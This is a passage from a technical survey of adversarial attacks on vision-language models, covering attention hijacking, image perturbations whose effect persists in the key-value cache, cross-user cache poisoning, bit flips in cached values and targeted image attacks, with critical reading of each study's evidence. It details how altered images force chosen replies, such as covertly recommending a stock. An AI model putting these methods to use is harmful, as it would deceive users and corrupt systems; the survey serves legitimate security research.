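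The protection also weakens on a different model. When Bai and colleagues tried perturbations made for BLIP-2 on LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4 per cent of the answers to private questions changed. On InstructBLIP, which uses the same type of encoder as BLIP-2, 53.8 per cent changed, but only 9.6 per cent became "unknown". The other changed answers counted as successes because they differed from the originals, so a reworded answer that still reveals the person's age would count too.

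## Attention and stored values inside the language model

The attacks on value features described so far act on the vision encoder, which in a model like LLaVA-1.5 processes the image before any question arrives. The language model then receives the image vectors (image tokens) and the question as one sequence, and every token of the reply draws on both through attention. If the reply attends mainly to the image, an altered image can force the same answer whatever the user asks. The image can continue to influence the reply after the model loses access to it, because the keys and values of the tokens that attended to it remain in memory.

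### One answer to many questions

An output-targeted attack usually optimizes an image for one question. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an image still forces the chosen reply when the user asks something else. They used 100 harmless image-question pairs and five target replies, including "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." With full access to the victim model, they altered each image within a budget of 16/255. They then tested each altered image with the original question, five rewordings and five unrelated questions written for other images.

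An attempt succeeded only if the reply matched the target character for character. This is much stricter than the test used by Kim and colleagues, who counted changed answers. Each table cell gives the success rates for the original, reworded and unrelated questions, in that order.

| Victim model | Standard attack on output words | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69% / 52% / 24% | 98% / 86% / 67% |
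| InternVL-2.5 | 93% / 34% / 4% | 98% / 97% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27% / 12% / 2% | 88% / 79% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% / 83% / 30% | 98% / 89% / 65% |

Wang and colleagues looked at attention weights inside InternVL-2.5 to find out why the standard attack fails on new questions. As the search progressed, some heads in the middle layers gave more weight to image tokens and less to the question. This pattern persisted for new questions that still produced the target reply, but not for those that didn't.

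Their own attack rewards this pattern directly. It keeps the usual score for the target words and, in selected attention heads, adds a penalty whenever average attention per image token falls below a set multiple of the average per question token. The totals are far more lopsided than these averages. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens, so equal averages would already give the image about 29 times as much total attention as a 20-token question.

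Giving the image more attention weight can make an attack work on more questions. In this example, the first number in each vector is the pull towards the attacker's reply and the second is the pull towards an ordinary answer. The image tokens contribute (10, 0), one question contributes (0, 8) and another contributes (0, 12). If the image and the question get equal weight, the attention output is (5, 4) for the first question and (5, 6) for the second, so the attack works only on the first. If the image gets a weight of 0.9 and the question 0.1, the outputs are (9, 0.8) and (9, 1.2), so the attack works on both.

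Wang and colleagues express the same idea as a bound. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers the attacker's next word to the best alternative, and let T be the total attention on the question's tokens. To a first approximation,

|m(new question) − m(old question)| ≤ C · T,

where C is a constant that depends on the model and on the size of the question's value vectors. If the reply hardly reads the question, changing the question can't change the reply much.

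The bound doesn't explain why attention should stay on the image when the question changes, since the search uses only a few questions. Token order may be part of the reason. In a model that puts the image first, the image tokens never attend to the question, so their keys and values are the same for every question. Keys that attract attention from many different queries would then keep doing so, and the corresponding values would supply the same content each time. This remains a guess, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure keys or values separately.

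Removing parts of the attack gives better evidence than the attention plots. On InternVL-2.5, with the refusal as the target, the full attack succeeded on 99.6 per cent of unrelated questions. Without the attention term, it still succeeded every time on the original question and on 91 per cent of rewordings, but on only 14 per cent of unrelated questions. The full attack also optimizes over several wordings of the question, which gives it a small unfair advantage over the standard attack in the table. Adding the extra wordings to the standard attack raised its success on unrelated questions from 1 to 12 per cent, while Attention Hijacking reached 96 per cent without them.

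How the search shifts attention also matters. Wang and colleagues tried a version that pulls the attention weights towards an even spread over the image tokens, with none on the question. It succeeded on only 20 per cent of unrelated questions, barely more than the search without an attention term. They count this as an improvement that supports their explanation, but it could equally mean that attending to the image isn't enough. They don't report how far this version moved the weights, which would help decide between these interpretations.

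Attention can only mix what the values already contain, so the score for the target words is still needed to put content that favours the refusal into the image tokens. The attention term then makes the reply depend on that content.

Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse, optimizing a piece of text and pairing it with different images. The standard attack succeeded with 91 per cent of unrelated images, and adding the attention term raised this to 98 per cent. These rates would make sense if replies normally depend more on the text than on the image, but comparing the text and image attacks isn't a fair test of this. The text attack edited the vectors for its words directly, and this kind of representation-space perturbation has more freedom than an image attack.

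### How an image can outlast its removal

In the language model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its key and value never change once the model has computed them. The model therefore stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them for every later token.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks where it was taken. The tokens of the model's reply attend to the image, so from the second layer on, their keys and values depend partly on the image's pixels. If the system later removes the image's entries from the cache, the entries for the reply remain.

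Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, had already shown that an image altered within a budget of 8/255 can leave a VLM's answers normal until the user raises a topic the attacker has chosen. When asked which stock to buy, for example, the VLM recommends GameStop. The attack could still work after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, but the image remained in the context throughout, so the model could attend to it when the question came.

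In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) repeated this on Qwen3-VL-8B and then masked the image so that no later token could attend to it. With the image masked at the trigger question, the original attack never produced the target, and the model declined to recommend a stock, as it normally would. So the traces an image leaves in later tokens don't usually preserve this kind of attack.

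An image can still influence what the model says after the image is gone if the attacker optimizes it for those later answers. Dobre and colleagues did this for four targets, with the same budget of 8/255. An attack succeeded only if the VLM named the target at the trigger question and hadn't mentioned it earlier. The success rate was roughly 80 to 90 per cent of conversations for a stock and a fictitious political party, and 40 to 60 per cent for a car and a phone. The stock and party attacks used photographs of landmarks, while the car and phone attacks used everyday scenes, so the difference may come from either the targets or the pictures.

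These rates held whether the model lost access to the image just before the trigger question or right after its first reply. In the second case, the image's influence had to pass from that reply through the rest of the conversation. In a control where the model could never attend to the image, it never produced the target.

The effect weakens with distance, and at the longest contexts success for the phone fell to about 20 per cent. Images that Dobre and colleagues optimized over longer conversations lasted better, and 85 per cent of them still worked after 100 exchanges. But that figure counts only the best of three attempts for each photograph, and the average over all attempts was 42 per cent. The higher figure is still relevant because an attacker can choose which image to publish, but it doesn't describe a typical image.

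The effect also appeared in Gemma-4-12B, where 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the trigger question could not attend directly to the image in those layers. With the image masked, the attack succeeded in over 90 per cent of conversations with up to three intervening exchanges and in 73 per cent with six. The influence must have travelled through the other eight layers or passed from one group of tokens to the next.

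Some systems shorten a long conversation by having the model write a summary and discarding the rest. Dobre and colleagues tested a version that keeps the summary's keys and values as the model computed them. The attack succeeded in 89 per cent of conversations when the model could attend to the image while writing the summary, and in 70 per cent when the image was removed after the first reply. They counted any summary that named the target as a failure, which excluded cases where the summary's text stated the message openly. These rates are again for the best of three images. When they also required coherent replies and a coherent summary, the rates fell to 64 and 57 per cent.

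### Swapping the cache while keeping the text

The altered image may have changed the wording of earlier replies, and the model might still be responding to that wording after the image is masked. Masking the image therefore doesn't prove that the influence comes through the cache.

Dobre and colleagues separated the two. They generated a conversation with the altered image, then ran the same text through the model with the clean image. This gave two caches that matched token by token and differed only because of the perturbation. They split each cache into a block for the first exchange and a block for the later ones, combined blocks from the two caches, and asked the trigger question with the image masked. They repeated this with the text of a conversation about the clean image.

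The last two columns of the table show how often the model named the target, first for images optimized to survive masking at the trigger question, then for images optimized to survive masking after the first reply. The experiment includes only cases where the unmodified attack had worked, so the top row is 100 per cent by construction.

| Image that produced the text | Cache for first exchange | Cache for later exchanges | Masking at trigger | Masking after first reply |
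|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | Altered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered | Altered | Clean | 7% | 76% |
| Altered | Clean | Altered | 20% | 0% |
| Altered | Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Altered | Altered | 57% | 92% |
| Clean | Altered | Clean | 0% | 32% |
| Clean | Clean | Altered | 10% | 0% |

The fourth row combines the text of the attacked conversation with stored keys and values (the cache) from the clean image, and the target never appears. The fifth row combines text from a clean conversation with the altered cache, and the target still appears in 57 or 92 per cent of cases. The cache therefore carries the attack's influence, which the text alone cannot reproduce.

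The text still affects the attack's success, especially for images optimized for masking at the trigger, whose success falls by nearly half with clean wording. The replies that such an image produces may reinforce its effect, or the search may have fitted the image to such replies. These images also seem to act through the whole conversation, since neither block of the cache has much effect without the other. An image optimized for masking after the first reply acts mostly through the cache for that reply, and the attack can succeed even if the rest of the cache is clean.

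Dobre and colleagues next looked for a simple sign of the attack inside the model. They took the model's internal state just before it replied to the trigger question, with the attacked image as input, and subtracted the corresponding state for the clean image and the same text. They averaged these differences over a set of images to get a single direction, then measured how far an attack using an image outside that set moved the state along it.

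Successful attacks moved the state further than failed ones. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was between 0.90 and 0.95 at conversation lengths from 2,800 to 12,800 tokens. The test covered 788 conversations, all about the stock.

This result is weaker evidence about the cache than the swap is. The state comes from the last position before the reply, usually at layer 28 of 36, where the model may already be selecting its first word. The direction might therefore just separate "about to recommend" from "about to decline". Dobre and colleagues didn't test whether moving the state along the direction causes the recommendation, or whether removing that movement prevents it. A single direction at the last position also doesn't show how the earlier tokens stored the influence.

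### Editing the cache directly

In all these experiments, the attacker controls only the pixels of an image. Several other studies edit the cache of text-only models directly, which requires access to the running system or its memory. Like other representation-space perturbations, these edits don't show what an altered image could do.

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) let a model begin explaining espresso, then overwrote part of its cache with keys and values from a text about the life of stars. The topic changed in 64 of the 108 settings that overwrote every layer and in none of the other 216, which included those that overwrote a quarter of the layers. Some replies later returned to coffee, and several ended with the summary table that the model usually gives for the espresso question. Ganesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model plans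 parts of its answer early and stores the plan in the cache.

An overwrite like this replaces the model's record of what it has written, so a change of topic isn't very surprising. In the cache-swap test, the stored entries always corresponded to the same words as the visible text and differed only in the effect of a small image perturbation. The two studies therefore support different conclusions, although both show that the cache can override the visible conversation.

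*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on services that save time by reusing a passage's cached keys and values whenever the passage appears again, even after different text. An attacker can send the service a common passage with chosen text in front of it. The passage's cached keys and values then reflect the attacker's text, and the service may reuse them for another user whose prompt contains the passage. The attacker never touches the cache directly, and the other user's prompt contains nothing suspicious.

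Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94 per cent, which matches the average share of answers that changed at all in their main experiment. The model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted in about 90 per cent of cases. As in the persistent image attack, the harmful input is gone but its influence remains in the entries of harmless tokens. However, Zhang and colleagues' attack depends on a service that reuses entries out of context, whereas Dobre and colleagues needed only a system that keeps them within one conversation.

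### Keys and values apart

Most of this evidence concerns keys and values together. Dobre and colleagues, Ganesh and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all replaced or altered both. Wang and colleagues rewarded certain attention weights, but their altered images also changed the values.

Zhang and colleagues measured keys and values separately in reused passages. The keys differed by about 50 per cent, and the values by about 25 per cent, from those computed for the same passage with no text before it. These figures don't show that keys matter more, because even a large change to a key has little effect if it barely alters the attention weights.

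In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) added noise to cached keys, rotated them or set them to zero, without changing the values. The model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 77.4 to 7.2 on a test of finding answers in a passage. Correct values are therefore of little use if the model combines them using the wrong attention weights. But accuracy on another task stayed at 60 per cent under milder changes.

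A key set to zero gives a score of 0 with every query, and softmax turns that score into a positive weight. The model still uses the token's value, but the weight no longer reflects how well the token matches the query. Hossain and colleagues describe setting a key to zero as removing it, which is misleading.

Other groups changed only values. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flipped a single bit in a cached value vector, which made five language models give the attacker's chosen answer on classification tasks nearly every time. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that such tests are limited because a classification is either corrupted or not, whereas a written answer can change and remain coherent.

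Yamamoto and Matsuura measured that difference in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026). They also flipped single bits in cached values, but in Qwen3-8B and at random positions in an opening text that all requests shared. The flips either reversed a number's sign or changed its size by up to half. The table shows results for the changes in size, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly before the flips.

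| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.3% |
| Multiple choice | 64% | 3.8% |
| Trivia | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the changes were harmless. Even without a flip, changing which requests the server processed together altered 11 per cent of the programming answers and made 1.5 per cent of the multiple-choice answers wrong. Flips did damage almost only on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway when Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled several answers.

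Changing one value can thus decide an answer or make almost no difference. Al Nahian and colleagues chose a position that strongly influences the output and a bit that greatly changes the number's size, while Yamamoto and Matsuura chose random positions and made smaller changes. An image perturbation differs from both because it makes small, coordinated changes to many keys and values.

The cache-swap test could separate keys from values with one more step. After building the two caches from the same text, an experimenter would combine the clean keys with the altered values, and then the altered keys with the clean values. If the first combination still produced the target, the image's influence would lie mainly in the content that earlier tokens had stored. If only the second did, the influence would lie in which tokens the model reads. If neither did, the attack would need both the altered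 keys and the altered values.

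## Comparison with attacks aimed at output words or final embeddings

An attacker who wants a VLM to call a dog a cat can target value features, as V-Attack does. Other attacks target the words of the answer, the final image embedding, the projector's output or the features at several encoder layers at once. The choice affects how much of the model the attacker must be able to inspect, how precisely they can control the answer, how long the search takes and whether the attack depends on the user's question.

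### Working back from chosen words

An output-targeted attack scores an altered image by the probability of the answer the attacker wants. If that answer consists of tokens t₁ to t_L, the score is

J = P(t₁ | image, question) × P(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × … × P(t_L | image, question, t₁, …, t_L₋₁).

The search follows the gradient of this score back through the whole model. The attacker can target any text the model can write, including a sentence that no picture could show.

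Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, claim control over each token of the output. Their attack, VMA, made VLMs respond to a request to describe an image with the full name of a machine-learning conference. Projected gradient ascent had not given them this control on LLaVA, so VMA uses running averages of past gradients and replaces each pixel value with a free number z:

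pixel value = low + σ(z) · (high − low)

Here low and high are the smallest and largest pixel values the budget allows, and σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Every z therefore gives a permitted pixel value, so no clipping is needed during the search.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues attacked four open VLMs in 500 cases each, combining 10 images, 5 prompts and 10 target sentences. The average success rate was about 91 per cent. However, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the target had "manipulated" the response, which is a looser criterion than an exact match. The results table doesn't state the perturbation budget, and its rows for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which looks like a copying error.

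Another experiment gives better evidence that VMA can control a single token. VMA suppressed the token that ends an answer, and in more than 70 per cent of cases the VLMs kept writing until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. There is no obvious way to specify such a goal in an attack on value features. Controlling the exact wording isn't new, though. Wang and colleagues credit Bailey and colleagues' "image hijacks" of 2023 with making a model output specific strings.

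The VMA paper reports that longer targets are harder. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer would have a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. The paper also reports that VMA transfers poorly between architectures, which is unsurprising because the search can exploit quirks of a particular language model.

The success of output-targeted attacks also depends on the question. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated experiments on CroPA, an attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2024. They tried to make OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to prompts that the search had not used, with a budget of 16/255, and counted only exact matches. Images made with one prompt succeeded in 29 per cent of cases, images made with ten prompts in 61 per cent, and CroPA images, also made with ten prompts, in 77 per cent.

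CroPA gets this improvement by making the questions harder during the search:

min over δ, max over η: L(image + δ, question + η)

The loss L is low when the VLM is likely to give the target answer. The attacker chooses the pixel change δ to lower L, and chooses η, a change to the vectors of the question's words, to raise it. The image therefore has to work even when the question's vectors are changed to resist the attack. η is a representation-space perturbation, but the attacker discards it after the search, and the user asks an ordinary question.

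### Matching the final image embedding

An attacker without access to the language model can aim at the encoder's final image embedding. AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, has two versions:

J_text = cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(T))

J_image = cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x_T))

Here φ and ψ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and T is the caption the attacker wants. The second version compares the altered image with x_T, a picture that a text-to-image model generates from that caption.

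This kind of score carries little information about where things are or which parts of the image should stay the same. Suppose an image embedding is the average of two patch vectors, (10, 0, 0) for a dog and (0, 10, 0) for grass. Replacing only the dog with a cat gives (0, 5, 5), which has a similarity of 0.71 with the direction for "cat". Replacing the grass as well gives (0, 0, 10), with a similarity of 1, so the search favors removing the grass. A target caption that mentions the grass would reduce the problem, but the score still wouldn't link the cat to the dog's patch.

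M-Attack (2025) also matches the altered image to a target picture. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes M-Attack's main addition as random resizing and cropping during the search, intended to cope with the ways commercial services process images before reading them. A pattern that works only at one exact position scores badly when the crop moves. M-Attack also uses an ensemble of three CLIP encoders, which favours changes that affect all three over those that exploit a weakness in one.

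Changing an image's embedding is much easier than steering it towards a chosen target. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tests two attacks based on the squared distance between embeddings. The untargeted attack pushes an image away from its original content, and the targeted attack pulls it towards a randomly chosen second image. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of at least 93 per cent of descriptions on each of four VLMs, according to a language model that compared them. The targeted attack matched the second image in 41 per cent of cases on Granite-Vision, 26 per cent on FastVLM, 9 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision.

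The targeted attack's success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed at about 2 per cent even with four times the perturbation budget. Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to the attack, but the flat rate suggests that the search may have failed to find good perturbations, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does and many more. A stronger search might do better.

### Measuring at the projector or at several layers

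*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents IPGA, which takes its measurements at the projector. It targets the Q-Former, the connector in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP that reduces an image to 32 vectors. Each of the Q-Former's 32 learned queries uses attention to collect information from the encoder's features. Developers first train the Q-Former to match and describe images, then attach it to a particular language model. IPGA uses the Q-Former from before it is attached, so its search isn't tied to any VLM's language model.

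IPGA's score combines three parts. The first is the similarity between the target text and the closest of the Q-Former's 32 vectors. The second is the probability that the Q-Former's text module will generate the target, and the third is the module's prediction of whether the image and text match. IPGA also uses the final image embedding when the goal is to replace a whole scene.

Cao and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but in their tests on open models, the surrogate contained the victim's own vision encoder, which is grey-box access under Mei and colleagues' definition. The shared encoder also helps explain why IPGA works on LLaVA. LLaVA has no Q-Former, but the perturbation still alters the encoder features that LLaVA uses.

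SGHA-Attack generates a pool of images from the target caption and selects the five that match the caption best. It then moves the altered image's features towards a weighted mixture of the selected images' features, both at the final embedding and at three layers in the upper half of the image encoder. At each of these layers, it compares the class tokens and the average patch features. Another loss term compares the altered image's class token with the target text at a similar depth in CLIP's text encoder.

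Wang, Luo and colleagues added these parts one at a time, which gives a fairly clean test of how layer depth affects the attack. With only the final match to the target text, the attack produced the target caption on LLaVA in 27.6 per cent of cases. Adding the reference pictures at the final embedding raised this to 66.1 per cent. Using them at the three intermediate layers instead gave 92.9 per cent. On BLIP-2, the final embedding gave 83.3 per cent and the intermediate layers 92.3 per cent.

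The large gain on LLaVA makes sense if its projector, like LLaVA-1.5's, never receives the output of the encoder's last block. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth, because only the intermediate term includes averaged patch features. It also doesn't test value features, but it shows that an attack can benefit greatly from using other intermediate features of the encoder.

### Access, control and cost

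| Where the attack measures success | What the attacker must inspect | What the attacker can specify | Computing cost | Dependence on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output words (VMA, CroPA) | The whole victim model, unless the attack transfers | Exact wording | Highest, because each gradient passes through the language model | Strong, unless the search covers many questions |
| Final embedding (AttackVLM, M-Attack) | A similar encoder | A caption or a target picture | Low | The search uses no question |
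| Projector (IPGA) | A similar encoder and a first-stage Q-Former | A caption, or a statement about one detail | Two to three times AttackVLM's | The search uses no question, but the statement may answer an expected one |
| Several encoder layers (SGHA-Attack) | A similar encoder | A caption | About twice AttackVLM's | The search uses no question |
| Value features (V-Attack, VEV-UAP) | A similar encoder | One object to replace, or general disruption | Low per step, because the gradient stays inside the encoder | The search uses no question |

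An attack whose search uses no question can still fail on some questions, because a user might ask about something the attack left intact. Conversely, an output-targeted image can sometimes work beyond its original prompt. One VMA image made LLaVA give the same false answer to two differently worded questions about who invented the World Wide Web.

How much compute an attack saves by leaving out the language model depends on the VLM. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder held between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model uses the same encoder as the 3-billion one, so attacking the encoder takes the same compute for both. CroPA, which requires the whole model, took Mittal and colleagues over six hours for 50 images, or about seven minutes each. VEV-UAP's search takes three hours but has to run only once for any number of images.

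Running times from different papers aren't directly comparable, but each paper also reports AttackVLM's running time on the same hardware. IPGA took 2.3 times as long per image as the version of AttackVLM that uses a generated picture, or 2.8 times as long with an extra term that protects unrelated content. Compared with the same version, SGHA-Attack took 2.3 times as long and M-Attack took 2.5 times as long.

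Success rates need the same care. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested several attacks with one budget, 8/255, on the same 1,000 pairs of images and target captions, with GPT-4 judging whether the VLM's caption matched the target:

| Victim model | AttackVLM, text | AttackVLM, picture | M-Attack | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 9.9% | 94.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% | 9.3% | 95.7% |
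| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% | 11.1% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 73.4% |

M-Attack's scores here are misleadingly low because Wang, Luo and colleagues followed AttackVLM's procedure for these open models, not the one M-Attack was designed for. When they used M-Attack's procedure on commercial models, M-Attack did better than AttackVLM.

IPGA's results can't simply be added to the table as another column. Cao and colleagues also used a budget of 8/255, the same kinds of images and captions, and a GPT-4 judge, but in their test AttackVLM's picture version scored 47.3 per cent on LLaVA, which is lower than in the table, and 34.2 per cent on LLaVA-NeXT, which is more than twice as high. Because the same method scored so differently in the two tests, a gap between IPGA and SGHA-Attack would mean little. Within Cao and colleagues' test, IPGA beat AttackVLM's picture version by 18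 percentage points on BLIP-2, but by only about 5 on LLaVA. V-Attack is even harder to compare, since its main test used a different budget and scoring rule.

### Adding values to an output-targeted attack

An attacker with full access can use the output words and the value features together. Mittal and colleagues tested this by adding a value loss to CroPA. They first had an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draw a picture of the target text. They then searched for a perturbation that made the VLM say the target and also made the encoder's middle-layer values resemble those of the generated picture:

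L_total = L_words + λ Σ [1 − cos(V(x + δ), V(x_T))]

L_words is CroPA's usual loss, V stands for the values, x_T is the generated picture, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The idea comes from VEV-UAP, but this loss pulls the values towards a target instead of away from their original state. (The equation printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would push the values away from the target. The paper's explanation and pseudocode both describe pulling them closer.)

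Mittal and colleagues used the single word "bomb" as the target and a budget of 16/255. They tested general questions, questions about the image, classification and captioning, and counted an attempt as successful only if the VLM produced the target text. The table gives the results on BLIP-2. Its middle column comes from a separate experiment in which they kept CroPA's loss but started the search from a perturbation that already matched the generated picture's final embedding.

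| Task | CroPA | CroPA with embedding-based start | CroPA with value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 81.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Image-specific questions | 91.0% | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Classification | 95.0% | 90.2% | 97.9% |
| Captioning | 69.6% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Average | 84.3% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

The value loss raised the average by 12.5 percentage points. Captioning improved by 28.5 points, while classification had little room to improve. On OpenFlamingo, the average rose from 82.3 to 92.7 per cent, and captioning again gained the most.

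Some of this improvement comes from the picture of the target that the new loss gives the search, which ordinary CroPA doesn't have. The embedding-based start also uses such a picture, and it achieves about two-thirds of the gain without any value loss. Values may account for the remaining four points, but this comparison is also unfair because the start influences only the beginning of the search, whereas the value loss acts throughout.

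The two methods may also have used different encoders. The settings listed for the start specify a standard CLIP encoder, which has 24 blocks, while the value loss used layers 14 to 29 of BLIP-2's encoder. If the encoders did differ, the start aimed at embeddings that BLIP-2 doesn't compute. A proper control would keep the generated picture, encoder and schedule the same and replace the values with patch features, queries or the final embedding. Mittal and colleagues didn't run this control, and they tested the value loss with only one target word.

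The OpenFlamingo result deserves extra caution. Three of the four task scores in the row for ordinary CroPA match, to four decimal places, those in a row elsewhere in the paper for a different method, model and target phrase. At least one of the two rows is probably wrong.

Mittal and colleagues also tested the BLIP-2 images on other models, this time counting any incorrect answer as a success. The value loss raised the success rate from 50.7 to 68.5 per cent on InstructBLIP, from 30.4 to 53.3 per cent on LLaVA and from 14.4 to 23.4 per cent on OpenFlamingo. The rate was highest on InstructBLIP, which has the same type of encoder as BLIP-2, as expected from an attack on the encoder's features. The paper gives conflicting success rates for images made on OpenFlamingo and tested on BLIP-2, with 10.1 per cent in one table and zero in an appendix table.

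### Whether values give finer control

Nie and colleagues claim that attacking value features gives finer control. V-Attack beat a matched attack on patch features, but they didn't measure how often the rest of the description was preserved. Cao and colleagues did measure this for their projector attack, IPGA, which therefore has more direct evidence of precise editing.

For such edits, they extend IPGA with a term that protects unrelated content. The extended attack, IPGA-R, selects the three Q-Former vectors most similar to the target text and penalizes any change in the other 29:

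penalty = Σ ‖q_i(x + δ) − q_i(x)‖²

In one example, the goal was to turn a brown house red without affecting a boy's snowsuit. The similarity between the target "red" and the best-matching vector rose from 0.18 to 0.36, while the similarity for "snowsuit" hardly changed. Attention maps placed "red" on the house and "snowsuit" on the boy. But these measurements come from the surrogate's Q-Former, so they don't show that any VLM would call the house red and still describe the snowsuit correctly. In another example, the victim model, MiniGPT-4, changed its answer about a material from wood to metal and still reported ripe apples in the picture.

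The main test used 1,065 images, each with a target question and an unrelated question about a different region. All five VLMs had answered both correctly before the attack. In the table, the first number is the share of target questions that received the attacker's answer, and the second is the share of unrelated questions still answered correctly. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Victim model | AttackVLM, text | IPGA | IPGA-R |
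|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.2% / 70.3% | 83.0% / 80.6% | 83.3% / 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.4% / 80.3% | 83.2% / 80.5% | 85.8% / 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.0% / 70.3% | 66.6% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 47.0% / 74.7% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 65.5% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.2% / 78.4% | 53.9% / 82.3% | 52.4% / 83.4% |

IPGA-R is clearly better than AttackVLM at changing the chosen answer, and it damages fewer of the others. Even so, nearly a quarter of the unrelated answers on LLaVA became wrong. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the attack achieved both goals on the same image, but the two rates imply that it did so for between 42 and 65 per cent of images with LLaVA and between 68 and 83 per cent with BLIP-2. Some unrelated questions were yes-or-no, so a VLM could answer them correctly by chance.

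AttackVLM, which targets the final embedding, preserved unrelated answers about as well as IPGA did without its protective term on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, but IPGA was better at changing the target answer on those models. Adding the protective term raised the share of unrelated answers preserved by 3 to 6 percentage points on the three models with a Q-Former, but by only 1 to 2 points on LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT. This difference fits the term's design, because it protects the Q-Former's vectors, which those two models don't use.

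So precise editing doesn't require an attack on values, and no one has shown that attacking values does this better than attacking the projector. V-Attack requires less access because it needs no Q-Former, and its selection step ties the change to particular patches. But it doesn't penalize changes to the rest, as IPGA-R does. A similar penalty would be easy to add for changes to the values of patches that V-Attack doesn't select, and its effect could be tested with paired questions like those of Cao and colleagues.

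## Transfer to models whose internals are hidden

Attackers can't inspect commercial VLMs such as GPT and Claude, so they usually rely on transfer. V-Attack, which uses value features, transferred with some success to GPT-4o and GPT-5. However, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's internal vectors normally fail on other models, while attacks on its input can succeed. V-Attack is scored on internal vectors but changes only pixels, so whether their argument applies to it depends on exactly what they proved.

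### Same outputs, different internals

Gupta and colleagues start with a simple network,

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ turns the input x into a vector of H numbers and w is a fixed set of weights that turns this vector into the output. They then build a second network from the first. It multiplies the internal vector by Q⁻¹, the inverse of some invertible matrix Q, and uses the weights Qᵀw:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

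Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, although their internal vectors may look nothing alike.

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, both networks process x + δ and their outputs still agree. The attack does exactly the same harm to both. Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector r to the internal vector. The first network's output changes by w · r. The second network gives

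(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + r) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qr),

so its output changes by w · (Qr). The harm is the same only if w · (Qr) = w · r, and for this to hold for every possible r, Qᵀw must equal w.

For example, let H = 2, φ(x) = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the output is 3. Let Q swap the two coordinates, so the second network has the vector (1, 3), the weights (0, 1) and the same output. Adding r = (−2, 0) lowers the first network's output to 1. In the second network, adding r changes the vector to (−1, 3), and the output stays at 3.

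To find out how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. If the attacker may add a vector of length ε at most, the best choice against the first network points along w, and it changes the output by ε‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the change in the second network divided by the change in the first:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Since Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so each is 1/H on average. R is positive half the time and negative half the time, with a mean of 0. Its average size is

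E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

For H = 1,024, the length of the vectors in LLaVA-1.5's encoder, this is about 0.025. The copied attack keeps 2.5 per cent of its strength on average, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. The paper says that the magnitude of the harm falls exponentially with H, but by its own formula the average falls only with the square root, so vectors four times as long halve it. The exponential fall applies to the chance of strong transfer, for which the paper gives the bound

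Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2).

At H = 1,024, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the strength is at most 1.2 per cent, and the chance of keeping a fifth is below three in a billion.

### Why attacks on value features can still transfer

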